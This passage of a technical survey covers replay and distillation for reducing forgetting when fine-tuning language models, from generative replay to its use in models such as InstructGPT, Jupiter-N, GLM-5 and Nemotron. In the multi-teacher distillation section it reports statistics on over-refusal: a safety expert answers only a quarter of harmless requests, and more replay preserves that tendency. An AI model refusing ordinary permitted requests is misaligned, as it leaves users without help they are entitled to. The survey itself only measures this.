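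The weaker task results for Qwen may come from its replay data. Qwen's original training data are unpublished, so Thede and colleagues used Nemotron's. A model can lower its loss on unfamiliar text by learning that text, without keeping its old abilities. Matching the original model's output probabilities, as in dark experience replay, would avoid this problem, because any change from the original outputs would count as forgetting. Thede and colleagues considered this but did not test it, because it requires storing or recomputing the probabilities for every token, whereas their method stores one number per text.

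## Experiments on replay generated by the model itself

A developer without a model's training data can use the model to generate similar text, because the model learned to predict that data. Replaying this text requires no stored examples, but it works only as well as the model can reproduce what it learned.

### From a separate generator to a single model

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, tried Robins's idea of rehearsing on random inputs with a network learning handwritten digits with shuffled pixels, and it did nothing to reduce forgetting. They therefore trained a second network, the generator, to produce realistic images of the old tasks. When a new task arrives, the old classifier labels the generated images, and the new classifier $S$ trains on both kinds of data:

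$$L = r\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{new}}}\big[\ell(S(x),y)\big]+(1-r)\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim G_{\text{old}}}\big[\ell(S(x'),S_{\text{old}}(x'))\big].$$

Here $G_{\text{old}}$ is the old generator and $r$ is the weight of the new data. A new generator trains on the same mixture of new and generated images, so that it can produce both when the next task begins.

Each generator learns partly from the output of the one before it, so errors can accumulate. Shin and colleagues trained one network on real handwritten digits and then four more in turn, each only on images and labels generated by its predecessor. Accuracy fell only from 98.8 to 98.6 percent. However, handwritten digits are easy to generate, and the method's performance is limited by the quality of its generator.

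*An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* describes a 2020 version of generative replay that merges the generator into the main network and replays hidden representations instead of images. A language model needs no separate generator, because it already generates the kind of data it learns from. Sun, Ho and Lee (2019) used this ability in *LAMOL* with the smallest GPT-2 model. They wrote every training example as a context, a question and an answer. The model learned to predict the answer from the context and question, and also to generate all three after a special start token. Before each new task, it generated examples of earlier tasks, equal in number to 5 or 20 percent of the new dataset.

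If all tasks share one start token, the oldest tasks soon disappear from the generated examples, because the model generates old tasks in the proportions it last saw. For example, if generated examples equal 1 percent of the new data, the first task makes up about 1 percent of training during the second task but only 0.01 percent during the third. Using a separate start token for each task keeps the proportions of old tasks equal.

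The table compares generated and real examples. The scores are percentages averaged over the tasks. The first column of scores is also averaged over all six orders of three tasks.

| Replayed examples | Amount relative to new data | Three tasks | Five tasks, largest first | Five tasks, smallest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39.3 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| Generated, one start token | 5% | 74.9 | 69.6 | 63.2 |
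| Generated, one token per task | 5% | 76.0 | 71.5 | 75.3 |
| Generated, one token per task | 20% | 79.5 | 74.3 | 76.9 |
| Real | 5% | 79.4 | 74.5 | 75.9 |
| Real | 20% | 81.0 | 76.0 | 78.2 |
| Joint training | – | 81.5 | 76.6 | 76.6 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that 5 percent real data beats 20 percent generated data, but this conclusion rests on a difference of 0.2 points in one task order, and the result reverses in the other. But at equal amounts, real examples always did better than generated ones, by 0.6 to 3.4 points when each task had its own token.

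The generated examples had faults. The model sometimes wrote a question about a film review after the start token for database queries, and it wrote one passage in which Gaddafi ruled Libya in the 1850s. False facts may do little harm in reading comprehension, where the answer comes from the passage, but they would matter more for a model that answers from memory.

Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, adapted the idea to models with 7 billion parameters. Their method has three steps:

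1. Show the original model two examples of an old task and have it write a similar one. Fine-tuning tends to weaken a model's ability to continue from examples, which is why the latest version doesn't do this.
2. Have the latest version answer the new question again, and keep its answer instead of the original model's.
3. Group the results into 20 clusters and replay the ones nearest the cluster centres.

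The example pairs come from 1 percent of the old training data, but a developer could also write them by hand. The table gives average scores for Llama-2-7B, which measure word overlap with the reference answers on a 100-point scale.

| Replay | 5 tasks | 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 17.3 |
| 1% of old data | 49.7 | 60.6 |
| 10% of old data | 50.3 | 61.5 |
| Self-synthesized | 52.2 | 63.2 |
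| Joint training | 53.1 | 64.7 |

Here the generated examples worked better than the real ones. Ten times as much real data raised the scores by less than 1 point, so more replay is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The generated examples may also help because they contain the model's own answers, which are easier for it to keep giving than the reference answers in the dataset.

### Why sampled text can stand in for the old outputs

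On text sampled from the old model, the next-token loss has the same expected value as the KL loss, up to a constant. Writing $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ for the probabilities that the old and current models give to a whole text $x$ shows what the constant is:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\log p(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\log q(x)\big].$$

The first term depends only on the old model, so training can't change it. The second term, including its minus sign, is the expected next-token loss summed over the text.

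Suppose that in some context the old model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the current model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The expected next-token loss is

$$-0.7\log 0.6-0.3\log 0.4\approx 0.632.$$

The old model's own expected loss is 0.611, and the difference of 0.022 is the KL divergence.

In the same example, the next-token loss gives a much noisier gradient than the KL loss. For the first token's logit, the KL gradient is always $0.6-0.7=-0.1$. The next-token gradient is −0.4 if the sampled token is the first one and +0.6 if it is the second. These values also average −0.1, but their standard deviation is 0.46. Training would need to average about 21 samples in this context to reduce the noise to the size of the gradient.

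The equivalence requires samples from $p$ itself. *LAMOL* samples only from the 20 most likely tokens at each position, so its replay trains the model to give every other token a probability of zero. A model that replays such text through many stages could gradually lose its rarer outputs.

### Tests from 2 million to 1 billion parameters

*Forgetting in Language Models*, published by Marek, Cho and colleagues in May 2026, tests this kind of replay with and without the full distributions. In its smallest experiment, a model with 2 million parameters learned to add three-digit numbers, then to reverse digits, then to sort them, then to add modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, the model forgot the earlier tasks each time it learned a new one. When a frozen copy of the model generated examples of the earlier tasks before each stage, the model forgot nothing. This is close to replaying real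 data, because the problems are so regular that the copy can reproduce them perfectly.

A larger experiment used a 205-million-parameter model, pretrained on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and then fine-tuned on 10 million tokens of mathematics. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned the mathematics, but its loss on web text rose. With LoRA, it learned less and forgot more than with ordinary fine-tuning. Matching the original model's probabilities on replayed text gave the least forgetting, whether the text was real or self-generated. Training on the same text with next-token loss did only slightly worse.

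Replay text is harder to generate from an instruction-tuned model because developers usually train such a model only on the answers, not on users' questions. When Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that begins every text, it wrote what looked like pretraining data, including the title of a clinical trial, an essay about Cinderella and a Python program.

Marek and colleagues fine-tuned this model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. As substitute data, they used pretraining text from OLMo 3, an open model. Matching the original model's probabilities with a KL loss almost eliminated forgetting, whether the text was substitute or self-generated. Training on the substitute text with next-token loss caused more forgetting than no replay. They suggest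 that with next-token loss the model has to learn a second unfamiliar distribution, while the KL loss only penalizes changes from the original model.

### Two conflicts with earlier results

Riemer and colleagues cut average forgetting from 15.4 to 5.4 points with next-token loss on substitute web text. They also tried text generated by the model itself and found it too repetitive to help. Both findings conflict with the results of the Verilog test.

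The length of training could explain the disagreement about substitute text. Riemer and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, each paired with one web text of at most 512 tokens, for a total of about half a million tokens of web text. They also trained only LoRA weights, which amounted to less than 0.5 percent of the model's size. The Verilog run had 200 times as many examples and continued until the loss on held-out Verilog began to rise. In a short run, web text may do little more than offset the effect of the new data, whereas a long run gives the model time to learn the peculiarities of the web text. Fine-tuning also did a lot of damage in the short runs, which left plenty of room for imperfect replay to help.

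The sampling method may matter most for self-generated text. An instruction-tuned model asked for examples tends to write similar ones each time, while sampling from only a start marker can produce almost any kind of document. Riemer and colleagues mention their attempt only briefly, so it is unclear which method they used. The models also differ, and Qwen may produce less varied text than Llama when given no prompt. Nobody has yet varied the training length, corpus and sampling method on one model, so these explanations remain guesses.

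In both studies, penalising changes in the model's output probabilities prevented most forgetting. The KL loss is therefore a safer choice than next-token loss on substitute text for a developer without the original data.

### The limit set by capacity

Replay can't preserve everything if the model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models store 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters could hold 1.5 to 3 megabytes. They pretrained one such model on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 per parameter, and another on 20 tokens per parameter, then fine-tuned both on Spanish.

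The lightly trained model improved its Spanish without losing English. The heavily trained model improved in one language only by getting worse in the other, and the weight on replay only determined how much it gained and lost. With a strong penalty, small or heavily trained models failed to reach the target loss on Spanish even after 100 passes over the data.

At the same pretraining loss, larger models forgot less, with or without replay, but replay reduced forgetting much more than extra size did. Riemer and colleagues found the opposite effect of size when fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. Qwen's models differ in pretraining loss as well as size, so the two comparisons don't measure the same thing.

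The limit may matter in practice, because developers now train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. But most of these experiments used models with no more than 46 million parameters, each learning one new task. The experiments also used model size and training length as proxies for capacity instead of measuring it.

Replay also allowed faster training, because the model could train at a high learning rate and still forget little. Without replay, a lower learning rate reduces forgetting but takes proportionally more steps to reach the same loss.

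### Training on the model's own answers

Self-generated text is on-policy data, meaning outputs sampled from the model being trained or a recent version of it. Reinforcement learning uses such data by having the model write answers and then making the better ones more likely. According to Riemer and colleagues, Shenfeld and co-authors showed in 2025 that reinforcement learning causes considerably less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, because its training data come from the model itself and because it usually includes a KL penalty that keeps the model near its starting point.

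The first reason is the size of the gradients. If a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.6 and the reference answer a probability of 0.01, the losses are 0.5 and 4.6, and learning the reference answer changes the weights far more. If both answers are correct, much of that change is unnecessary.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fill the replay buffer with the model's own answers. After each task, they have the latest model answer prompts from old tasks, keep the highest-scoring answers, and mix these with the new data in the next stage, which uses ordinary next-token loss. One version scores answers with each task's own test metric. The other uses the average log-probability the model gave its answer, which requires no reference answers.

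Both were tested on TRACE, with replay equal to 1 percent of the new data. The table gives average accuracy and backward transfer; negative backward transfer means forgetting. SDFT is a self-distillation method that trains the model to match the outputs of a teacher copy of itself, without replay.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 57.7 / −13.9 | 58.3 / −10.9 | 50.8 / −17.1 |
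| Stored reference answers | 65.5 / −4.3 | 65.9 / −3.4 | 58.3 / −5.4 |
| SDFT | 61.2 / −1.0 | 62.7 / −1.2 | 54.2 / −1.3 |
| Own answers, chosen by task metric | 66.1 / −2.3 | 68.0 / −2.0 | 59.3 / −2.9 |
| Own answers, chosen by confidence | 65.1 / −2.1 | 67.7 / −1.8 | 59.1 / −2.7 |

The accuracies here are averages of the published scores for the eight tasks, because several of the paper's own averages don't match those scores. The first version of On-Policy Replay leads stored answers by 0.6 to 2.1 points when calculated from the task scores, compared with 2.2 to 3.6 points in the published averages. The task scores also look odd. The two Qwen models differ by exactly 0.40 points in 16 of the 24 cases without replay, with stored answers and with SDFT, which is very unlikely for separate training runs. I would therefore treat the accuracy gain as unproven. The reduction in forgetting is more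 consistent, at 42 to 46 percent on all three models, but it comes from the same experiments.

SDFT causes the least forgetting because it changes the model least, but Qwen2.5 scored only 27.8 on meeting summaries with SDFT, compared with 59.7 with stored answers. Selecting answers by confidence can keep wrong answers when the model is confident in them. This happened with Qwen2.5 on one set of arithmetic questions, where it scored 5 points lower than with stored answers.

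When the buffer grew to 10 percent of the new data, forgetting was 0.65 points with the model's own answers and 1.37 with stored answers from the dataset, but accuracy was about equal. Replaying the model's lowest-scoring answers increased forgetting to 3.47 points. The paper's abstract attributes the benefit to using the model's own outputs, not to their quality, while its discussion of this experiment calls selecting good answers decisive. The result fits the second explanation better, since the model's bad answers did worse than correct answers from the dataset. Replaying a random selection of the model's answers would test the first explanation.

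Chen and colleagues also derive a bound on forgetting in terms of the KL divergence between successive versions of the model on old prompts, then show that a training step on high-probability answers changes the outputs little. But the second result covers only a step on the replayed examples, and most forgetting comes from the new ones. The bound also holds only when the loss on the old prompts is near a minimum. Away from a minimum, a small change in the weights can raise the loss in proportion to the size of the change, whereas the KL divergence grows only with its square.

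### The previous model as teacher over five domains

*Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, published by Yiqiao Qiu in November 2026, combines on-policy data with output matching. The student, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, learns logic, mathematics, code, safety and instruction following in turn. The expert for each domain is a public model that other developers trained from the same student. The student answers a prompt, and training moves its token probabilities on that answer towards the expert's. On replay steps, the student from the previous stage replaces the expert, so the buffer stores only prompts.

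Each stage after the first has 21 steps on new prompts. With a shared budget, each of these stages also has seven replay steps, split among the earlier domains. Over the whole sequence, this gives logic 16 replay steps, mathematics 7, code 4 and safety 1. With a fixed share, each earlier domain gets its own three or seven replay steps per stage, except in the second stage, which always has seven.

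The alternative to replay is a recovery stage at the end of training. It trains the model on prompts from every domain, and the teacher for each prompt is the model saved at the end of that domain's stage. The table shows final scores in percent. The fourth column covers the 11 tests outside safety, and the last two show how often the model responded safely to harmful requests and how often it answered harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

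| Method | Steps | All 14 tests | Outside safety | Safe on harmful requests | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 104 | 42.9 | 43.8 | 12.2 | 94.7 |
| Shared budget | 132 | 46.7 | 46.1 | 48.3 | 83.1 |
| Three steps per old domain | 138 | 48.1 | 47.1 | 84.6 | 42.9 |
| Seven steps per old domain | 174 | 49.0 | 47.8 | 91.1 | 26.8 |
| Recovery stage, no replay | 139 | 48.6 | 47.3 | 95.2 | 21.0 |
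| Joint training | 208 | 49.0 | 47.3 | 92.1 | 28.8 |

Training with seven replay steps per old domain matched joint training, even though the previous student was the only teacher for old prompts. Both the amount of replay and its even spread across domains mattered. Three steps per domain raised the average by 1.5 points over the shared budget with only six more replay steps, 34 in total. Differences below about half a point could be noise from repeated testing, and separate training runs differed by up to 0.75 points.

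Part of the gain from more replay comes from refusals. The safety expert answers only 25.2 percent of the harmless requests, and more replay preserves its tendency to refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. If refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones count equally, the shared budget moves ahead, averaging 48.5 against 47.5 for seven steps per domain. Outside safety, seven steps per domain still leads by 1.6 points.

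Some of the measured forgetting also came from a change in answer format. After the first three stages without replay, the score on one logic test had dropped by 7.4 points because the student had started to put its answers in a box that the test's software didn't read. With those answers counted, the score had risen by 2.0 points.

### How the cost of replay grows

A fixed share becomes expensive as domains accumulate. With seven steps for each of $k-1$ earlier domains, stage $k$ has $7(k-1)$ replay steps. Replay takes as many steps as new learning by the fourth stage, and by the fifteenth it takes

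$$7\times 14=98$$

steps, compared with 21 on new prompts. Over $K$ stages the total is

$$\sum_{k=2}^{K}7(k-1)=\frac{7K(K-1)}{2},$$

which is 70 for five stages and 735 for fifteen. Tripling the number of domains multiplies the replay by more than ten, while the steps on new prompts only triple, to 315.

A shared budget avoids this growth but would leave each old domain with half a replay step at stage 15. More replay also reduces new learning somewhat. In the five-domain run, the score on instruction following, the newest domain, was 1.2 points lower with seven steps per old domain than with the shared budget.

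The length of a recovery stage grows only in proportion to the number of domains, reaching 105 steps for fifteen, but the stage needs a saved model from every stage. At 2 bytes per weight, fifteen copies of this student take about 45 GB, which costs little to store. Recovery therefore seems to need less training for long sequences, as long as users can wait until the end for the lost abilities to return. As a compromise for such sequences, Qiu proposes replaying within groups of about five domains and running a recovery stage after each group. No one has yet tested this scheme or a sequence of fifteen domains.

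### Merging the experts without training

The highest averages in the study came from TIES, which merges the experts' weights into the student without any training. It subtracts the student's weights from each expert's and keeps the largest 20 percent of the differences. For each weight, it finds the sign of the sum of the remaining differences, averages those with that sign and adds the result to the student's weight. If the remaining differences from three experts are +0.3, +0.1 and −0.2, their sum is positive, so the weight increases by 0.2, the average of the two positive differences.

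Merging all five experts at the end scored 52.3 on the 14 tests, more than 3 points above joint training. Merging each expert as it arrived scored 50.4 and required only the previous merged model and the original student.

The merged models were less safe than the replay model. When experts were merged one at a time, the model responded safely to only 19.6 percent of harmful requests, compared with 91.1 percent after replay with seven steps per domain. Merging all the experts at once reached 58.6 percent. The safety expert differs from the student by only 0.16 percent of the size of the student's weights, against 0.50 percent for the mathematics expert, so larger changes from other experts may have outweighed its contribution. The merged models answered far more harmless requests, 97.3 and 86.1 percent, and they still lead in the average when both kinds of request count equally.

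These experts are also unusually easy to merge, because they all started from the same student and changed very little. Distillation needs only the teacher's probabilities over the same vocabulary, so it also works when an expert has a different architecture and its weights can't be merged.

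## Replay in the training of released language models

Developers' technical reports describe replay in models far larger than most of those in controlled experiments. Such a report can show that a method can be used at full scale, but measuring how much the method contributed would also require training a version without it. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT in 2022, but the later reports include no such comparison for the released model where they describe replay and distillation.

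### Pretraining text in InstructGPT

InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, first on human-written answers and then by reinforcement learning from human preferences. The second step lowered scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. To limit this loss, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, mixed GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning. Training maximises

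$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y|x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi(x)\big].$$

Here $r$ is a predicted human rating of the answer $y$, $\pi$ is the current model, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model before reinforcement learning. The $\beta$ term is a KL penalty on the new prompts, much like Learning without Forgetting. The last term is plain experience replay, because maximising it minimises the next-token loss on old text. OpenAI used eight pretraining examples for every new answer, about 2 million in all, and set $\gamma$ to 27.8.

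Replay reduced the drops in performance on all the affected tests and raised the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, above GPT-3's. The model still scored below GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests, DROP and SQuADv2. Human raters liked its answers about as much as those of the version without replay. Both versions started from a model whose supervised training already included 10 percent pretraining data, so the comparison measures only the effect of the replay added during reinforcement learning.

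Ouyang and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty instead of replay. It substantially lowered the predicted ratings and never fully restored the two reading scores, even when the penalty kept the model close to GPT-3 itself. In supervised fine-tuning, however, Riemer and colleagues found that a KL penalty reduced forgetting more than replaying web text did. The results may differ because OpenAI could replay the original data, while Riemer and colleagues had only a substitute.

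Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model, including replay, took less than 2 percent of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. However, replay can also bring back faults learned from the old text, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that it may make some undesirable behaviours more likely.

### Original and self-generated examples in Jupiter-N

Jupiter-N, which the British company Locai Labs released in April 2026, is the clearest recent example of replay in a released model. It is a version of Nemotron 3 Super, an open NVIDIA model with 120 billion parameters, adapted to Welsh, British culture and command-line work. Because NVIDIA had published Nemotron's training data, Locai Labs could replay original examples as well as text generated by the model itself (Drayson, 2026, *Jupiter-N Technical Report*).

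| Training data | Examples | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Replay: original instruction-following data | 15,000 | 52.0 |
| Replay: Nemotron's answers to public chat prompts | 8,200 | 13.3 |
| Replay: Nemotron's extended reasoning traces | 2,060 | 3.3 |
| New: command-line sessions | 30,000 | 595.9 |
| New: Welsh conversations and translations | 57,500 | 45.7 |
| New: British culture and the model's identity | 3,410 | 1.6 |

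Replay makes up 22 percent of all examples but only about 10 percent of all tokens, because the command-line sessions average about 20,000 tokens each. However, training used sequences of 2,048 tokens. If it cut longer examples off at that length, replay's share of the tokens could have been nearer 30 percent.

Drayson describes the whole 22 percent as on-policy, meaning the unmodified Nemotron wrote it. The original training data can't fit that definition, because it predates the finished model. About 9 percent of the examples are replayed text that Nemotron wrote.

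The new data probably damaged old abilities more than a random selection would have. Drayson chose the 30,000 command-line sessions, out of 226,000, for which Nemotron was most uncertain about the first 32 tokens of its response, and unfamiliar examples tend to produce larger weight changes.

Training used LoRA for one pass over the mixture, with the next-token loss on the answers. It stored no logits, so this is experience replay, not dark experience replay. Training on the answers that Nemotron wrote also acts as a noisy form of output matching.

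The table gives scores in percent before and after this training. Both models could reason before answering, except in the two Welsh tests.

| Test | Nemotron 3 Super | Jupiter-N |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks (Terminal Bench 2) | 43.6 | 52.7 |
| Welsh science questions (ARC-Easy) | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| Welsh general knowledge (MMLU-Lite) | 56.0 | 61.3 |
| Instruction following (IFBench) | 69.7 | 73.8 |
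| Instruction following (IFEval) | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 93.6 | 94.0 |
| Harmful tasks completed (AgentHarm; lower is better) | 55.4 | 53.8 |

Some gains were measured on very few questions. Jupiter-N solved five more of 55 command-line tasks and nine more of 50 Welsh science questions. The mathematics and IFEval results are better evidence that old abilities survived, since those tests have 1,319 and 541 questions. But the evaluation leaves out English general knowledge, Nemotron's other languages and long documents. The lack of long-document tests is notable because Nemotron can handle a million tokens and this training used short sequences.

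Drayson credits replay with preventing forgetting, but there was no 120-billion-parameter run without it. A single pass with LoRA and a low learning rate might have caused little forgetting anyway. The nearest thing to a comparison comes from trial runs on a Nemotron model with 4 billion parameters:

| Trial run | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.7 | 85.8 |
| Without self-generated replay | 86.1 | 81.7 |
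| With self-generated replay | 88.2 | 81.1 |

Replay recovered most of the loss in instruction following, which the replayed answers covered, but none of the loss in mathematics. Drayson changed other training settings between runs and warns against treating the runs as a controlled experiment. In a second set of trials, with reasoning switched off, the model trained with added Welsh conversations scored 6.8 points below the original model on IFEval, even with self-generated replay. Because of the remaining IFEval losses, the final mixture also included original NVIDIA data.

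### Earlier stages as teachers in GLM-5

Other developers keep whole models instead of answers. The Chinese company Zhipu AI trained GLM-5 with supervised fine-tuning and then three stages of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, agent tasks and general conversation. According to *GLM-5* (2026), optimising for one objective after another can gradually degrade earlier abilities, so a final stage uses the last checkpoints of earlier stages as teachers.

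The stage draws prompts from the teachers' own reinforcement learning data, and the current model writes one answer to each. For every token $y_t$ of that answer, training computes

$$A_t=\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{p_{\text{student}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}$$

and makes the token more likely if $A_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the teacher gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the student gives them 0.6 and 0.4. If the student samples the first token, $A_t$ is 0.15 and the token becomes more likely. If it samples the second, $A_t$ is −0.29 and that token becomes less likely. Either way the student moves towards the teacher, and on average the updates reduce the reverse KL divergence between them.

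When the two models agree, $A_t$ is zero for every token, but the next-token gradient on stored answers can still be nonzero. Computing $A_t$ also takes only one answer per prompt, whereas GLM-5's reasoning stage used 32 to determine which were better than average.

*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes such a teacher as "a memory of a previous training stage". The method has the same aim as dark experience replay but stores neither answers nor outputs. *GLM-5* states that its distillation stage quickly recovers earlier skills, but its description of that stage includes no scores from before the stage or from a run without it.

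### Distillation between and after stages in the Nemotron models

Nemotron-Cascade 2, an NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters, has a similar stage in the middle of its training. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, place it after reinforcement learning on instruction following and on a mixture of question answering, tool use and structured output. Its three teachers have different roles:

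- The mathematics teacher is the model from before any reinforcement learning. Later training can shorten a model's reasoning and weaken its mathematics, so this teacher restores an old ability.
- The conversation teacher branched off from that same early model and trained on human preferences. It supplies an ability that the student has not yet learned.
- The third teacher comes from the two stages just completed and helps to keep what they taught.

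So only part of the stage is replay. In a run on mathematics alone, distillation raised the score on a competition test from 89.9 to 92.0 percent within 30 steps, matching the teacher. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 91.0 percent after 25 steps. On difficult conversation prompts, distillation raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps, while reinforcement learning reached 80.7 in 160. Both results show that distillation is fast, but the gain on conversation prompts mostly reflects new learning. Yang and colleagues don't report how the final model would have done without the stage.

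They also order the training stages to try to reduce forgetting. Instruction following comes first because training on it can harm conversation, while later training on conversation barely affects instruction following. Four more stages of reinforcement learning follow the distillation, with no recovery stage after them. The first, on human preferences, includes a KL penalty to protect other abilities.

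Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters, was distilled from more than ten specialised teachers in two rounds. The model from before distillation serves as the teacher in areas that no specialist covers, which pulls the student back towards its earlier behaviour there (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). The second round reuses teachers from the first. Of the 11 tests with published scores, nine improved in the second round, one stayed the same, and one, a coding test, fell from 90.0 to 89.0, a difference small enough to be noise.

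These scores show that the two rounds can add abilities without obvious losses on the tests covered. They don't separate the effect of the earlier version of the model from that of the specialists. The largest gains, such as a rise from 28.9 to 46.7 percent on office tasks, came from new specialists. Part of the office gain depended on brief supervised training on the teacher's data beforehand, since the score reached only 35.3 percent without it.

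The newest NVIDIA report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), is closer to replay. It describes two distillation stages for the Super model, each with a frozen copy of the student's starting point as one of the teachers. This "self-anchor" is the teacher for 5 percent of prompts in the first stage (roughly 770) and 10 percent in the second (roughly 4,100).

Before the second stage, NVIDIA stops using the teachers for agent tasks and reasoning and sends their prompts to the anchor, which is now the model from the end of the first stage. The student answers old prompts, and its previous version supplies the targets. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* tested this form of replay on a much smaller model. With enough replay, it did about as well as a final recovery stage or joint training. NVIDIA introduced the two-stage order because some scores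 peaked within a few steps and then declined. Its description of the stages does not include a run without the anchor.

### One joint stage in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek-V4 avoids most of this sequential training. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer trains separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A single student model then learns from more than ten of these specialists in one stage, which replaces the mixed reinforcement learning used to train the previous version.

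All the teachers are available at once, so the student has no earlier domain to rehearse while it learns a later one. Replay would become relevant if the developer later added an ability to the finished model and no longer had the specialists. *DeepSeek-V4* argues that the joint stage largely avoids the losses common in merging weights or mixed reinforcement learning, but its account of the method does not compare it with either.

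The stage trains the student to match the teachers' probabilities over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. To save space, DeepSeek stores each teacher's final hidden states and recomputes the logits during training, as GeRe does. It groups training examples by teacher, so each processor needs only one teacher's output matrix in memory at a time. The hidden states come from running the teachers on text the student has just written and are kept only temporarily, so they are not a buffer of past experience.

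### Examples, outputs or whole models

The table classifies each approach by what the developer keeps.

| Model | What the developer keeps | Who writes the training answers | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Original pretraining text | The authors of that text | ER, with a KL penalty on new prompts |
| Jupiter-N | Original examples and the base model's answers | The original dataset and the base model | ER |
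| GLM-5 | Old prompts and models from earlier stages | The current student | Neither |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Prompts, earlier models and one branch | The current student | Neither |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Prompts, specialists and the student's starting point | The current student | Neither |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Prompts, specialists and each stage's starting point | The current student | Neither, but close to replay with the previous model as teacher |
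| DeepSeek-V4 | Specialists, with hidden states stored briefly | The current student | Neither |

None of these developers describes storing logits from earlier training and matching them later, as dark experience replay does. A large developer has less reason to do this, since it can store the earlier model and use it to compute logits for any text.

The reports differ on how much of a teacher's output distribution to match. *DeepSeek-V4* matches the whole distribution because estimates from single sampled tokens are noisy and often make training unstable. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that matching either the whole distribution or only the most likely tokens brought no benefit and worsened results on some agent tasks. Neither report gives scores for its comparison.

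NVIDIA suspects that its teachers gave unreliable probabilities on text they would rarely have produced, and that matching every probability amplified the errors. Many of those teachers had different supervised training from the student. When the purpose is to prevent forgetting, the teacher can be an earlier version of the same model, which should be more likely to produce text like the student's, so the problem may be smaller. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* notes that neither GLM-5's developers nor developers who use a joint stage compare the two pipelines with equal amounts of training.
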